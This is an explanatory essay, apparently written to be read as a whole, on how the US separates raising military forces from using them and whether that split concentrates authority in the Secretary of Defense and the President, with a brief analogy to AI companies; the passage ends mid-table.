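# How dividing lower military command concentrates authority in the Secretary of Defense and the President, and the parallel for AI companies

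## How does US law separate raising forces from using them?

The United States runs its armed forces through two chains of command, one for raising forces and one for using them. In the first, three civilian-led military departments administer the five military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force). The departments organize, train and equip forces and provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct operations (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Each combatant command is a headquarters that uses forces from several services, either in a region of the world or for a function such as cyber operations.

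The Department of War's public guide, *Chains of Command*, calls the two chains administrative and operational. The administrative chain runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the civilian secretaries and uniformed chiefs of the services. The operational chain runs from the President through the same Secretary to the eleven current combatant commanders. In September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth command, for autonomous warfare (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Secretary of Defense has also used the title Secretary of War since September 2025, under an executive order, but the statutes keep the older name.

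Most of the rules are in Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes. Under Section 113, the President appoints the Secretary, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. Subject to the President's direction and to the law, the Secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over the whole Department of Defense. The provisions on both lines of authority, one for raising forces and one for using them, repeat this phrase to show who is subordinate to whom.

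### One destroyer on two lines

The Navy provides the crew and equipment for USS Bainbridge, a guided-missile destroyer based in Norfolk, Virginia, under a statute that closely matches the Army's. The Army statute, section 7013 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, gives the Secretary of the Army authority to conduct "all affairs" of that department. It lists twelve functions, including recruiting, organizing, equipping, training and maintaining, but not fighting. The service secretary's powers are also subject to the control of the Secretary of Defense and to the chapter of Title 10 on combatant commands.

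In port, a Bainbridge sailor answers to the commander of a destroyer squadron, then to a group commander, then to a type commander, the admiral responsible for all ships of one kind. Under revised U.S. Navy rules, only type commanders may man, train, equip and maintain the ships in their charge. A combatant commander who wants better-trained crews or a different radar cannot order them, because a combatant commander's legal powers cover only the forces assigned to that command. The commander can make the need known, and the service secretary is legally required to run the department in a way that meets the combatant commands' operational requirements.

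The Navy also decides when a ship is ready. In March 2025 Bainbridge joined the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford in the Atlantic for the last large exercise before a deployment, according to DVIDS's *USS Gerald R. Ford conducts an integrated phase training event*. "When we finish this, we're certified and ready to go on deployment," the admiral in charge of the carrier's group told reporters, including one from Janes (2025). When another carrier's group finished the same exercise a year later, the recommendation to certify it went to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, a Navy headquarters, according to DVIDS's *George H.W. Bush Carrier Strike Group Completes COMPTUEX* (2026). The other line of command decides where a certified ship goes and what it does there.

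Bainbridge left for the Mediterranean on June 24, 2025. The Department of War explains that a deploying ship leaves its home port's fleet and joins the fleet that covers its new area. Orders then pass from the combatant commander to the Navy headquarters within that command, to the numbered fleet, and to the ship's task force. Section 164, *Commanders of combatant commands*, in the U.S. Code gives combatant commanders authority over "all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics". They may organize and use their forces as they consider necessary for the mission, and may suspend officers from duty.

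In November the carrier's group moved from Europe into the area of U.S. Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean and Latin America south of Mexico. Hegseth had directed the group to support a presidential directive against drug trafficking and criminal organizations, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gerald R. Ford Carrier Strike Group Enters U.S. Fourth Fleet* (2025). On February 13, 2026, President Trump told reporters that he had ordered the carrier to the Middle East, according to ABC News's *Trump says USS Gerald R. Ford aircraft carrier headed to Middle East* (2026). The group finished its deployment in Operation Epic Fury under a third combatant command, Central Command, and the U.S. Navy recorded its homecoming in *The World’s Largest Aircraft Carrier and Strike Group Return* (2026). By then Bainbridge had served under four numbered fleets in eleven months, as the Navy videographer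 Lutz (2026) noted.

Before the Ford's group was sent on to another theater, the Navy's top admiral had said he would push back against a longer deployment for the ship, according to the defense news site TWZ. A service chief has good reason to worry about long deployments, since the Navy has to repair the ships and retain the sailors. But he could only advise, because the decision to send the group on belonged to the Secretary and the President.

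A sailor's administrative chain stays the same for as long as he or she belongs to the ship, including while the ship is at sea. Under section 165 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the service secretary remains responsible for the "administration and support" of forces he or she has assigned to a combatant command, subject to the commander's authority. Spending for the combatant commands also typically flows through the military departments, and the Congressional Research Service has found no public way to track it directly.

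### Who may move a force, and who may change the chain

Section 162 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Defense control over the movement of forces between the services and the combatant commands. The service secretaries "shall assign specified forces" to the combatant commands, but only as the Secretary of Defense directs. Once a force belongs to a combatant command, it can leave only by the Secretary's authority, and under procedures that the Secretary writes and the President approves. The Secretary of the Navy could not have called Bainbridge home from the Caribbean on his own authority, nor could the head of Southern Command have kept it there on his.

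Until 2016, the service secretaries had to assign "all forces" to the combatant commands, except those that carried out the departments' own functions and a few others. The Secretary of Defense chose which command received which force. In 2016, Congress replaced "all" with "specified" and added that any force not assigned stays with its department. The Secretary of Defense therefore now also decides how many forces the departments assign to the combatant commands, within a force structure that the President prescribes for each command.

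Not every move is a formal transfer. The Pentagon distinguishes a lasting assignment from what amounts to a loan for a particular mission. The Navy wrote that Hegseth "directed" the carrier's group to support a mission, and did not mention a new assignment. The distinction affects which commander holds which powers over the ship during a loan, but the Secretary approves both loans and assignments.

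The second detail is that the operational chain of command is a default. It runs from the President to the Secretary, and from the Secretary to the combatant commander, "unless otherwise directed by the President". On the ordinary meaning of those words, a President could give orders directly to a combatant commander, bypassing the Secretary, or route them some other way. The subsection sets no conditions that the President must meet first and does not require the President to give reasons or notify anyone.

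The phrase applies only to the chain that leads to a combatant command. The provisions that place the military departments under the Secretary contain no matching phrase, although the Secretary acts subject to the President's direction there too. The phrase also does not appear to let the President make the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a commander, because a separate section rules that out. The subsection does not settle whether a President could use the phrase to put a White House adviser in the Secretary's place.

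The neighboring provisions contain similar exceptions. Forces assigned to a regional or functional command are under its commander unless the Secretary directs otherwise. The commander has the listed powers unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. A combatant commander must agree to the choice of his immediate subordinates, but the Secretary may waive that requirement in the national interest. In each case, only the Secretary or the President can set aside the default.

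### The Chairman, and the places where the lines overlap

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff outranks every other officer in the armed forces but commands neither line. Under section 152 of the U.S. Code, he "may not exercise military command" over the armed forces or the Joint Chiefs, the body in which the heads of the services sit. His job is to advise and to relay orders and requests. Under section 163, the President may have orders to the combatant commanders sent through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask him to oversee the commands' activities, but Congress specified that this oversight gives him no command authority. The Chairman also presents the combatant commanders' needs to the rest of the department, including their requests for better equipment, which go to the services that buy it.

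Below the Secretary, the jobs of raising forces and using them overlap somewhat. Combatant commanders have authority over joint training and over the parts of administration and discipline that their missions require. Congress gave Special Operations Command and Cyber Command what the Congressional Research Service calls "unique legal authorities". When President Trump set up Space Command in 2018, a year before the Space Force existed, he made it the "Joint Force Provider and Joint Force Trainer" for space operations forces, so one command did some of both jobs.

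A single officer can also hold a post on each line. The Army's new Western Hemisphere Command, under a four-star general, serves as the Army component of two combatant commands and also includes Army forces in the United States that remain under the Secretary of the Army. That general has two sets of superiors and controls only part of either line. Given such exceptions, it is too strong to claim that nobody below the Secretary of Defense ever prepares and uses the same forces. But no officer has general authority over both the services and the combatant commands, and the Secretary of Defense settles any doubt about where the boundary lies. He decides which administrative powers a combatant commander needs, and he may move support work from a service to another part of the department.

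### How the structure arose

The law took four decades to reach this form, mostly because the services kept control of operations. After the Second World War, President Truman wanted the services to work together more closely, while others feared that a fully unified military would threaten civilian control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which had no collective power of command. Yet in the years after 1947, individual service chiefs held executive responsibility for the new unified commands, which let them influence operations. In 1958 President Eisenhower, who wanted greater unity of command, won a reorganization that removed the military departments from the operational chain of command. In practice, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*, each service kept a headquarters inside every regional command, and those headquarters often put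 orders from their own service in Washington ahead of the regional commander's. Admiral William Crowe, who had led such a command, complained of service officers "who stood between me and the forces in the field".

Reformers in Congress based their case for changing the law on two failures. In April 1980 a mission to rescue 53 American hostages in Iran failed at a desert rendezvous, where a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died. The units had trained separately and met for the first time there, with four commanders on the scene and no agreed plan. In October 1983 a bomb killed 241 servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. European Command was nominally in charge and had tried to improve security there, but its deputy commander felt that the Marines really worked for the Navy: "We could advise, of course, but no more." Investigators found 31 units in Beirut that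 reported directly to the Pentagon. In 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which established most of the rules described above, gave combatant commanders clear authority over their forces, and allowed 90 days to put the new assignments into effect.

Congress thus strengthened the force employers relative to the force providers, but it put neither under the other. An Army general who trains a brigade answers to the Army's chief of staff and the Secretary of the Army, but the commander who later sends that brigade into battle answers to neither of them. The lowest-ranking official with authority over both the general and the commander is the Secretary of Defense, whose only superior is the President.

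## Why would dividing the lower levels strengthen the top?

The Secretary of Defense is the lowest common superior of the general who trains a brigade and the commander who uses it, meaning the lowest-ranking person with authority over both. Whether dividing the lower levels strengthens the top depends largely on how high that person ranks.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. It is an inference that joins ideas from sociology, the economics of organizations and the study of civilian control of the military. It has five premises:

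1. To use a large force for more than a short time, someone has to prepare it (recruit, train, equip and supply it) and someone has to command it.
2. A person with authority over both functions can prepare and use a force without the agreement of any equal.
3. A law or an order gives the two functions to different people, and neither of them can command or dismiss the other.
4. When those two people disagree, only someone with authority over both can settle the matter by giving an order.
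5. The lowest-ranking person with that authority is at or near the top of the hierarchy.

So nobody below that person can both prepare and use a force on their own authority, and disputes between the two functions go up to that person unless the people involved settle them privately.

The literature on companies directly supports the premise about disputes. *Antitrust Enforcement and the Modern Corporation* (Williamson, 1972) argues that managers commonly settle conflicts inside a company by ordering an outcome. Two separate companies can rarely do this, because they would first have to agree on an impartial arbitrator and then on rules of evidence and procedure. If they needed the arbitrator often, Williamson added, that person would become a manager "in fact if not in name". The general and the commander already have such a manager in the Secretary.

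The argument therefore supports the claims that fewer subordinates can act alone and that more disputes reach the top. It does not follow that the top can now do things it could not do before, because none of the premises describes a limit on the President that the division removed.

Dividing the lower levels gives the President no new abilities, because the single head of any hierarchy already has authority over all of it. The division does change how far up the hierarchy the lines of authority first meet. If one army chief both trains and commands the troops, the lines meet at the chief. If one officer trains them and another commands them, the lines meet at the Secretary, and there is one fewer person who could turn the army to a purpose of their own.

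Power is partly a matter of how a leader compares with possible rivals. In that sense, a President gains power when subordinates each lose half of their functions, even if the President's own ability to get a given thing done stays the same or falls.

### An invented example

A hypothetical country has an army, a navy and an air force, and three theaters of operations: north, south and west. At first, the chief of each service both prepares and commands its forces. Five people hold both functions, because the three chiefs hold them for their own services and the Secretary and the President hold them for all three. The country then appoints a commander for each theater and leaves the chiefs with preparation only. Now only the Secretary and the President hold both functions.

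The reform can also send more disputes to the Secretary. Suppose the north needs troops urgently and the army's reserve division is half trained. Before the reform, the army chief weighed the two needs and decided. Afterwards, the northern commander wants the division now, the army chief wants three more months, and the Secretary has to choose if they cannot agree. Adding three commanders to the three chiefs under the Secretary raises the number of pairs of officers who might quarrel from three to fifteen, and nine of those pairs consist of a chief and a commander.

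However, the division also lets commanders settle some disputes that used to reach the Secretary. Before the division, when the army and the navy disagreed about an operation in the north, only the Secretary could overrule both chiefs. Now the northern commander has forces from both services and can settle the question without the Secretary. This was much of the purpose of the 1986 reform in the United States. The Secretary therefore handles more arguments about whether a force is ready and fewer about how different services should fight together. Whether the Secretary's total workload rises depends on which kind is more common.

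Suppose the President gives an improper order, such as to surround the legislature with troops. Before the reform, the President needed the army chief to agree. After it, the President needs the chief to prepare and supply the troops and a theater commander to lead them. If each officer independently refuses with probability 0.3, the chance that both obey is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The division has raised the chance of at least one refusal from 0.30 to 0.51, so by this measure it has made the President weaker.

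The 0.51 figure depends on the officers deciding independently. The chance of a refusal would stay at 0.30 if they always decided alike, and would rise to 0.60 if they never refused together. Officers who attended the same schools and consult the same lawyers will probably tend to agree, which would put the true figure somewhat below 0.51.

A more important assumption is that a refusal is final. Suppose instead that the President can dismiss an officer who refuses and appoint someone more compliant, who refuses with probability 0.1. The chance of a lasting refusal in any one post is then 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With two posts it is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.06, which is still roughly double the chance with one post but very small. If the President can replace a second objector in the same post, the chance falls by roughly another factor of ten. The calculation leaves out the time replacements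 take and the publicity they attract, both of which could matter a great deal in a crisis.

The division also offers less protection if the troops are already trained and supplied when the order arrives, because the army chief can no longer stop it by refusing to prepare them. Only the commander can still do so, so the chance of stopping the order is the same as with a single officer.

| | One officer needed | Two officers needed | Two officers, but the force is already trained |
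|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a refusal stops the order, with no replacements | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a refusal stops the order, with one replacement per post | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The same arithmetic applies to officers who want to act without orders. Suppose each officer has a 0.1 chance of being willing to do so. Before the reform, the chance that at least one of the three chiefs was willing was 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.27. After it, a willing chief also needs a willing commander, and the chance of finding at least one of each is about 0.07. Needing a second person's cooperation is a serious barrier for a chief, who cannot dismiss an unwilling commander and appoint a friend. It is a much smaller barrier for the President, who can do both and already could before the reform.

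Here too, the protection is weaker when the force is already trained. A theater commander with well-supplied troops does not need a chief's help to misuse them for a few days. The commander may also have forces from all three services, whereas a chief in the old system had only one. The division therefore protects better against slow efforts, such as building a private army, than against fast ones.

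### Formal and real authority

Even when a dispute reaches the Secretary, a subordinate may effectively decide it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about a matter will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. The paper notes that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

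In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn about a set of possible projects. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can improve the odds by making more effort. An informed superior picks the project that he or she likes best, which is worth *B*. An uninformed superior approves the informed subordinate's favorite, which is worth on average only a fraction *α* of *B*. Before the cost of effort, the superior can therefore expect:

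*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For example, if *E* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5, the superior decides 60 percent of the time and the subordinate 20 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, neither knows enough to act.

These numbers change when the superior has more people to supervise. In an extension of the model, supervision becomes harder as the total attention that the superior gives to all subordinates increases. Each additional subordinate makes it harder to attend to the others, so *E* falls. The superior is then less likely to overrule the subordinates, so they make more effort and *e* rises. In the invented country, the Secretary went from three direct subordinates to six. Suppose that this cuts *E* from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.7. The Secretary would now decide 30 percent of matters, and the officers 49 percent. Even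 if twice as many matters reached the Secretary's desk, the Secretary would really decide no more matters than before.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-designed organization is always somewhat overloaded, because a superior who is too busy to interfere gives subordinates a reason to show initiative. Urgency has a similar effect, since a superior with little time investigates only superficially and is more likely to approve whatever subordinates propose. Superiors may also choose to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

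The model also shows why a superior with the final say may learn less from subordinates. The further a subordinate's aims are from the superior's, the more reason he has to withhold information that the superior could use to overrule him. A Secretary who decides every dispute about readiness might therefore receive less candid readiness reports.

All of this casts doubt on the idea that sending more disputes upward strengthens the top in everyday business, but it is less reassuring about an improper order. A President who wants troops around the legislature does not need a subordinate to discover the project or explain its benefits. In the model's terms, *E* is close to 1, and formal and real authority are nearly the same. A refusal might stop the order, but the basic model leaves refusals out. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the superior's choices never leave the subordinate worse off than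 doing nothing, so the subordinate has no reason to refuse or quit.

### Companies organized by function

Large companies ran into the problem of overload decades before economists modeled it. A company organized by function has separate departments for activities such as manufacturing and marketing. No department head has authority over everything to do with a product, so disagreements between the departments that make and sell it can end up with the chief executive. The chemical company Du Pont had this structure until 1921. It had expanded into many new products after the First World War, and its senior administrators were spending most of their time on daily operations and could understand little of what was happening across the company.

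Du Pont and General Motors were two of the main cases in *Strategy and Structure*, a 1962 book by the business historian Alfred Chandler. Langlois (2025) recounts in *Business History as Institutional History* that Chandler found that companies expanding into new products and regions replaced organization by function with separate divisions, each responsible for a product or a region. This left top managers free to take a long view. Williamson later interpreted the change as separating problems by speed, with the divisions handling frequent, short-run disturbances and the head office handling slower, strategic ones. A later management paper, *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, takes a similar point from Williamson, that divisions relieve managers' "communication overload."

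The management scholar Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in fives*, also associated functional units with centralized power, in what he called the machine bureaucracy, where jobs are specialized and formalized. This fits the argument about the lowest common superior but does not prove it, because machine bureaucracies also depend on standardized work and stable surroundings, and either might explain why so much power stays at the top.

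Aghion and Tirole suggested that organizing companies by division instead of by function probably shifted real authority down to the division heads. Once a division has its own profit figure, headquarters can judge and reward its head by results. This gives the head more reason to take initiative and headquarters less reason to interfere.

A military that separates preparing forces from using them moves partly in the opposite direction. A service chief who trains and commands a force resembles the head of a division, while one who only trains it resembles the head of a functional department. An AI company that gave training and deployment to different departments would also be dividing by function. If creating divisions moves real authority down, dividing by function might move it back up. This is only an analogy, since the studies of companies were not about armed forces. It is also incomplete,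 because theater commands resemble the regional divisions Chandler described, so the reformed military is organized partly by function and partly by region.

The comparison with companies suggests that division also makes it harder for the top to tell who is responsible for a failure. When a company organized by function loses money on a product, it is hard to tell whether the factory or the sales department is at fault. Likewise, when a force fails in battle, the commander can blame how the service chief trained it, and the service chief can blame how the commander used it. The Secretary has to judge between them and may know less about the failure than either one.

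### Who gains when subordinates compete?

Mutual blame can also help a superior, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other would prefer to hide. Before command was divided, a chief who opposed an operation might have stopped it by reporting that the troops were not ready, and the President might have had nobody else to ask. Under divided command, a theater commander who wants the operation has a strong reason to dispute that report.

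*Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, an 1896 essay by the German sociologist Simmel, describes how a subordinate can profit from a quarrel between superiors. A subordinate who depends completely on both is often miserable, because each demands full service and blames the subordinate for what the other compelled. But if the subordinate has even a little freedom, the quarrel becomes an advantage, because the rivals compete for support. Simmel called the person who benefits the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Medieval vassals, for example, could hold land from several lords and swear loyalty to each, which gave them security against any one lord. Unfree men could have only one master and had no such protection.

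When two officers quarrel, the President above them is also a third party, and both need the President's decision. Most of Simmel's examples concern a weak third party, so applying the idea to a ruler extends it. His essay also contains a warning for the ruler. Dividing the functions gives the troops two sets of superiors, and a unit commander with some freedom of action can appeal to one against the other. Aghion and Tirole noted the same possibility in companies where an employee has several bosses, though they added that bosses with conflicting interests may watch more closely or veto more often. The service chiefs appear to benefit from such a position. In an economic analysis of their behavior, Wood (2026) attributed their considerable independence to the difficulty of monitoring them and to their having several principals whom they can play against each other.

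The argument is closer to another observation in Simmel's essay, that when superiors stand one above another, the highest and the lowest often combine against the middle. After the Norman Conquest, an English king could summon men to fight, call them to his courts and tax them without going through their lords. Elsewhere, nobles held judicial, economic and fiscal powers over the peasants on their land, and a government could reach the peasants only through the nobles. For a long time those nobles were able to nullify laws made for the peasants' benefit. A service chief who prepares, supplies and commands a force is somewhat like those nobles. Taking command away from the chief lets the President reach the troops without going through the chief.

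The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* summarized the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky's argument that rivalry between the US military services gives civilian leaders information and leverage. He was disputing the conventional view after the Second World War, which held that rivalry wasted money and weakened central control, and called for more unification. The services at first opposed the 1986 reform, but later championed "jointness", or cooperation among themselves, to protect themselves from civilians who might play them off against one another. CNAS's *Interservice rivalries* (2020), a think-tank commentary, urged the Secretary of Defense to play them off by making them compete to solve operational problems and giving the winners more money.

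These proposals work only if the subordinates compete. The defense scholar Sharon Weiner, in a passage quoted by The National Interest, wrote that the budget battles of the 1950s taught the services that rivalry could hurt them. In the 1960s they developed routines for compromising among themselves to minimize civilian interference. A chief and a theater commander could do the same. If they privately agree on when a division will be ready, the Secretary never hears about their dispute or learns what it would have revealed.

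Competing services can often do the same job, which gives the President alternatives. In the United States, for example, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Air Force all fly strike aircraft. If either of two services can carry out an order alone, the order fails only when both refuse, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in the invented example. Dividing functions between officers instead gives each a possible veto. If an order needs both a chief and a commander, it fails when either refuses, and the probability is 0.51.

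Overlap can therefore let a President do things that a single unwilling service would have prevented. But in the example, the three services existed before the reform separated preparation from command, so the separation did not create this ability and may even reduce it. Before the reform, a President whose army chief refused an order could turn to the navy chief. In the north, both services' forces now answer to one theater commander, and if that commander refuses, the President has to replace or bypass the commander.

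## Did the Secretary and the President gain power in practice?

The members of Congress who drafted the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 wanted the Secretary of Defense to gain power, and by most accounts he gained it at the expense of the services. It is less clear how much of that gain came from separating the people who raise forces from the people who use them.

*Has It Worked?* (Locher, 2001) lists nine objectives that the drafters adopted, the first of which was to strengthen civilian authority. James Locher had led work on the Act as a staff member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he knew the drafters' aims at first hand but was also partly judging his own work. He described the overarching goal as balancing the interests of the individual services against those of the joint force. The President appears in the list only as someone who should receive better military advice.

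President Eisenhower had connected the division to civilian control much more directly. Locher wrote that Eisenhower intended his 1958 reorganization to strengthen that control. Eisenhower complained that the original postwar law had produced "little more than a weak confederation of sovereign military units". But the services kept their hold on operations after 1958, so for almost three decades the division existed in law but added little to the Secretary's power.

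Congress had its own reasons to keep the Secretary weak. Its members had direct links to the services and their suppliers, and scattered authority gave members more bargaining power over where to build ships and station battalions. Some also feared that a well-organized executive branch would put Congress at a disadvantage. Congress reversed itself in the report accompanying the 1986 Act, declaring that the Secretary had "sole and ultimate power within the Department of Defense" on any matter where he chose to act.

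Until then, the services had held something close to a veto. During the Second World War, the Joint Chiefs acted only when they all agreed. When the British proposed diverting steel from battleships to convoy escorts and landing craft, one member said the vote looked like three to one. Admiral Ernest King, who headed the Navy and commanded its fleets, replied that the Joint Chiefs were "not a voting organization on any matter" that touched the Navy's interests. The services could still block proposals after the war. Before 1986, a proposal in the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs, went through five levels of review, and each service could in effect block it at every level.

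Locher found that by 2001 nobody disputed the Secretary's ultimate authority in the department. But Congress had made at least three changes at once. It gave the combatant commanders real authority over their forces, which completed the division between raising forces and using them. It confirmed the Secretary's supremacy inside the department. It also let the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs give military advice in his own name, which ended the services' vetoes over that advice.

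Only the first of these changes divided lower command, and the Secretary would probably have gained from the other two without it. A country could let its service chiefs both train and command their forces, and still take away their vetoes and state in law that the Secretary may overrule them. The division itself had the narrower effect of stopping the services from moving units in and out of a region without the approval, or even the knowledge, of the commander there. This helped the regional commander first, and helped the Secretary mainly because he decides which commander gets which forces.

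Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, did not welcome the reform. In 1982 he asked the Joint Chiefs to study reorganizing their own body, and when they recommended against major changes, he and President Reagan agreed. The Pentagon still opposed the legislation when Congress passed it in 1986. If Weinberger had expected the reform to give him much more power, he might have been keener on it, although he may also have valued good relations with the chiefs, all of whom opposed reorganization by mid-1983.

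### Whether influence went to the Chairman and the commanders

Another reading of the record is that the Secretary gained legal authority while the Chairman and the combatant commanders gained the real influence. John Lehman, who had been a civilian service secretary himself as Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, charged in 1995 that the new Joint Staff was becoming more like the German general staff, a central corps of military planners that came to overshadow Germany's civilian government during the First World War. He also objected that the Chairman's new role had limited the "policy- and priority-setting roles of the service chiefs and civilian service secretaries".

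His complaint shows that a reform can strengthen the civilian at the top while weakening the civilians one level down. Locher, however, thought the Act had clarified and strengthened the service secretaries' roles within their own departments.

Locher's grades give the rival reading some support. He gave the Act A's for improving military advice, clarifying the commanders' responsibilities and matching their authority to those responsibilities, but a B-minus for strengthening civilian authority. The drafters had hoped for a Joint Staff as capable as the Secretary's civilian staff. By 2001 the Joint Staff was much more capable, partly because the civilian staff's work had weakened, and Locher thought this had reduced civilian influence on decisions. The regional commanders had also taken on a diplomatic role, because no other government agency had officials in the field responsible for a whole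 region.

Christopher Bourne, a Marine Corps officer, argued in a 1998 *Joint Force Quarterly* article, *Unintended Consequences of the Goldwater-Nichols Act*, that the Act could weaken civilian control even as it raised the Secretary's legal standing. In his view, it had concentrated military advice, and the staff who prepare it, under a single officer, and civilian leaders find one authoritative military opinion harder to reject than several competing ones. The usual reply is that before 1986 civilians heard whatever advice all the services could accept, rather than competing opinions. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, called that advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". The other Joint Chiefs may also still send the Secretary and the President their dissenting views.

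Locher saw the Chairman as the Secretary's ally. He wrote that earlier policy disputes had set civilians against the military, but that disputes after the Act usually set the Secretary and the Chairman against the services. That could be true even if the Chairman, with a better staff, often led the Secretary. The military historian Richard Kohn worried about an erosion of civilian control, while Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College thought the Act's contributions were "marginal at best".

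Events since 2025 provide only a little evidence on this question. President Trump fired one Chairman in February 2025. His successor, General Dan Caine, was reportedly among the senior officers who warned about the resources a long campaign against Iran would require, but the campaign went on. A determined President can evidently overrule or replace a Chairman, but these events show little about how much a Chairman shapes the many decisions on which a President or Secretary has no strong view.

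### One official's time, information and staff

Before the 1986 Act, 42 people reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, and the drafters tried to reduce that number. Through the two lines of authority alone, three service secretaries and eleven combatant commanders now report to him. A service secretary who provides forces and a commander who uses them might disagree about whether a unit is ready or where it should go, and there are 33 such pairs. The Secretary also oversees the department's agencies and his own large staff, deals with Congress and advises the President.

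No Secretary can look closely at all of this, so better-informed subordinates often have the real authority. Locher noticed that Secretaries had seemed reluctant to use their new powers fully. He did not say why, but they may have lacked time and capable staff.

The services kept much of their authority over weapons buying. Under the Act, the military departments exist largely to meet the combatant commanders' needs, and the Chairman gained ten new duties concerning resources. Yet fifteen years later the services were still paying for systems designed for the Cold War, and a joint council that was supposed to review their choices had "rubber-stamped" them. Locher graded this part of the reform a D. A Secretary can order a carrier to another ocean in an afternoon, but changing what the Navy buys takes years of attention, and the Navy has more people working on those purchases than he does.

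Information was a problem in operations too. Before 1986, the Joint Chiefs showed their contingency plans only to the Secretary among civilians, and only once the plans were complete. Military planners often had to guess at the political assumptions. The Act had one of the Secretary's senior civilian deputies help guide and review the plans. Locher still found barriers between civilian policymakers and military staffs during crisis planning, when a Secretary has the least time to find out what he has not been told.

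### The orders book and the objections of August 2026

Decisions about sending forces abroad, or keeping them there longer, reach the Secretary in a classified document called the Secretary of Defense Orders Book. It lists the ships, aircraft, troops and weapons available around the world and reflects the President's priorities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military chiefs warn Hegseth that Iran war is weakening forces*, a summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Force providers and force employers can both comment. Leaders who disagree with an order answer "non-concur", meaning they object but will carry it out. The Secretary thus settles disputes between the two lines as their lowest common superior.

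The edition of August 14, 2026 covered forces for the war against Iran, then almost six months old. Four senior leaders formally disagreed with requirements to keep supplying forces for it: Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, and the heads of European Command, Southern Command and Pacific Command (called Indo-Pacific Command until June; Simkins, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*, 2026). The leaders of the Army and the Air Force agreed to continue their deployments but warned of substantial risks, according to Israel National News' *Secret document to Hegseth* (2026), another summary of the Post's report.

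Caudle reportedly told Secretary Hegseth that only about a quarter of the Navy's destroyers were ready to deploy, and that the Navy could not keep up its contribution indefinitely without a defined end point. The regional commanders objected because the Pentagon had redirected ships and aircraft from their commands to the Middle East, which left them less able to train and carry out their own missions.

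The forces stayed, and all four objectors indicated that they would comply. Under the August 14 edition, soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division, which had mobilized 2,000 troops in March, were to stay in the Middle East at least through September, and numerous Air Force units were expected to stay into 2027. The Pentagon also expected to extend the tours of units that operate Patriot air defenses.

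In November, soon after a third aircraft carrier arrived in the region, lawmakers complained that the Asia-Pacific had none, according to the Associated Press' *Trump’s pick for Navy secretary acknowledges the Iran war is straining military* (2026). The acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, conceded to senators that the war was "a strain on our Navy". The third carrier may have been sent under a later order, but the Pacific commander's objection clearly had not kept a carrier in his region.

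The Pentagon first responded that it bases such decisions on current threats, the President's priorities, and the advice of the Chairman and the combatant commanders. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, left the service chiefs off that list of advisers but acknowledged that the services supply risk assessments. *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (Basu, 2026) reports that he later called non-concurrences from generals "standard" and the publication of classified assessments from the orders book "a crime". The details come from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, but Parnell did not deny that the objections existed and disputed only their significance.

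If he is right that objections are standard, the episode is weak evidence of a crisis. It would be better evidence about the structure, because disputes between and within the two lines would routinely go to the Secretary. The Pentagon does not discuss individual non-concurrences, so outsiders cannot tell how often four senior leaders object at once. They also cannot tell how often a Secretary gives way, since those cases might never be reported.

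Caudle's position in this depended on the division between raising and using forces. Admiral King, who held both functions, could have kept destroyers in port on his own authority unless a superior stopped him. Caudle prepares ships but does not command them in operations, so he had to put his case to the Secretary and accept the answer.

The other three objections arose instead because the United States divides its operations by region. European, Southern and Pacific Command use forces, as does Central Command, which was running the war, and all four were competing for the same ships and aircraft. Someone above the regional commanders would have had to choose between them even if each had recruited and trained his own troops. The main dispute in August was therefore as much between theaters as between those who prepare forces and those who use them.

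The Secretary could also have prevailed if command had not been divided. He and the President have authority over a service chief whether or not that chief commands ships in battle, so they could have ordered a Navy chief with that command to keep his destroyers in the Gulf. Such a chief would have had more ways to resist, by moving the ships slowly or by controlling what the Secretary heard about them. In August the Secretary had separate assessments from the services and from several commanders. Most contained similar warnings, so he could not use one side's evidence to counter the other's, but he went ahead anyway.

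Caudle did keep some influence, but it works more slowly. If three quarters of the destroyers are not ready, no order from the Secretary can make them ready by next week. In this sense, the force provider's objection is a forecast, and its effects may come a year or two after the decision.

### Dismissals, vacancies and blocked promotions

Hegseth and Trump have also replaced much of the senior leadership. The table lists six posts at or near the top of the Pentagon that changed hands or fell vacant between February 2025 and October 2026.

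| Post | What happened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Trump fired General C.Q. Brown in February 2025 | General Dan Caine succeeded him |
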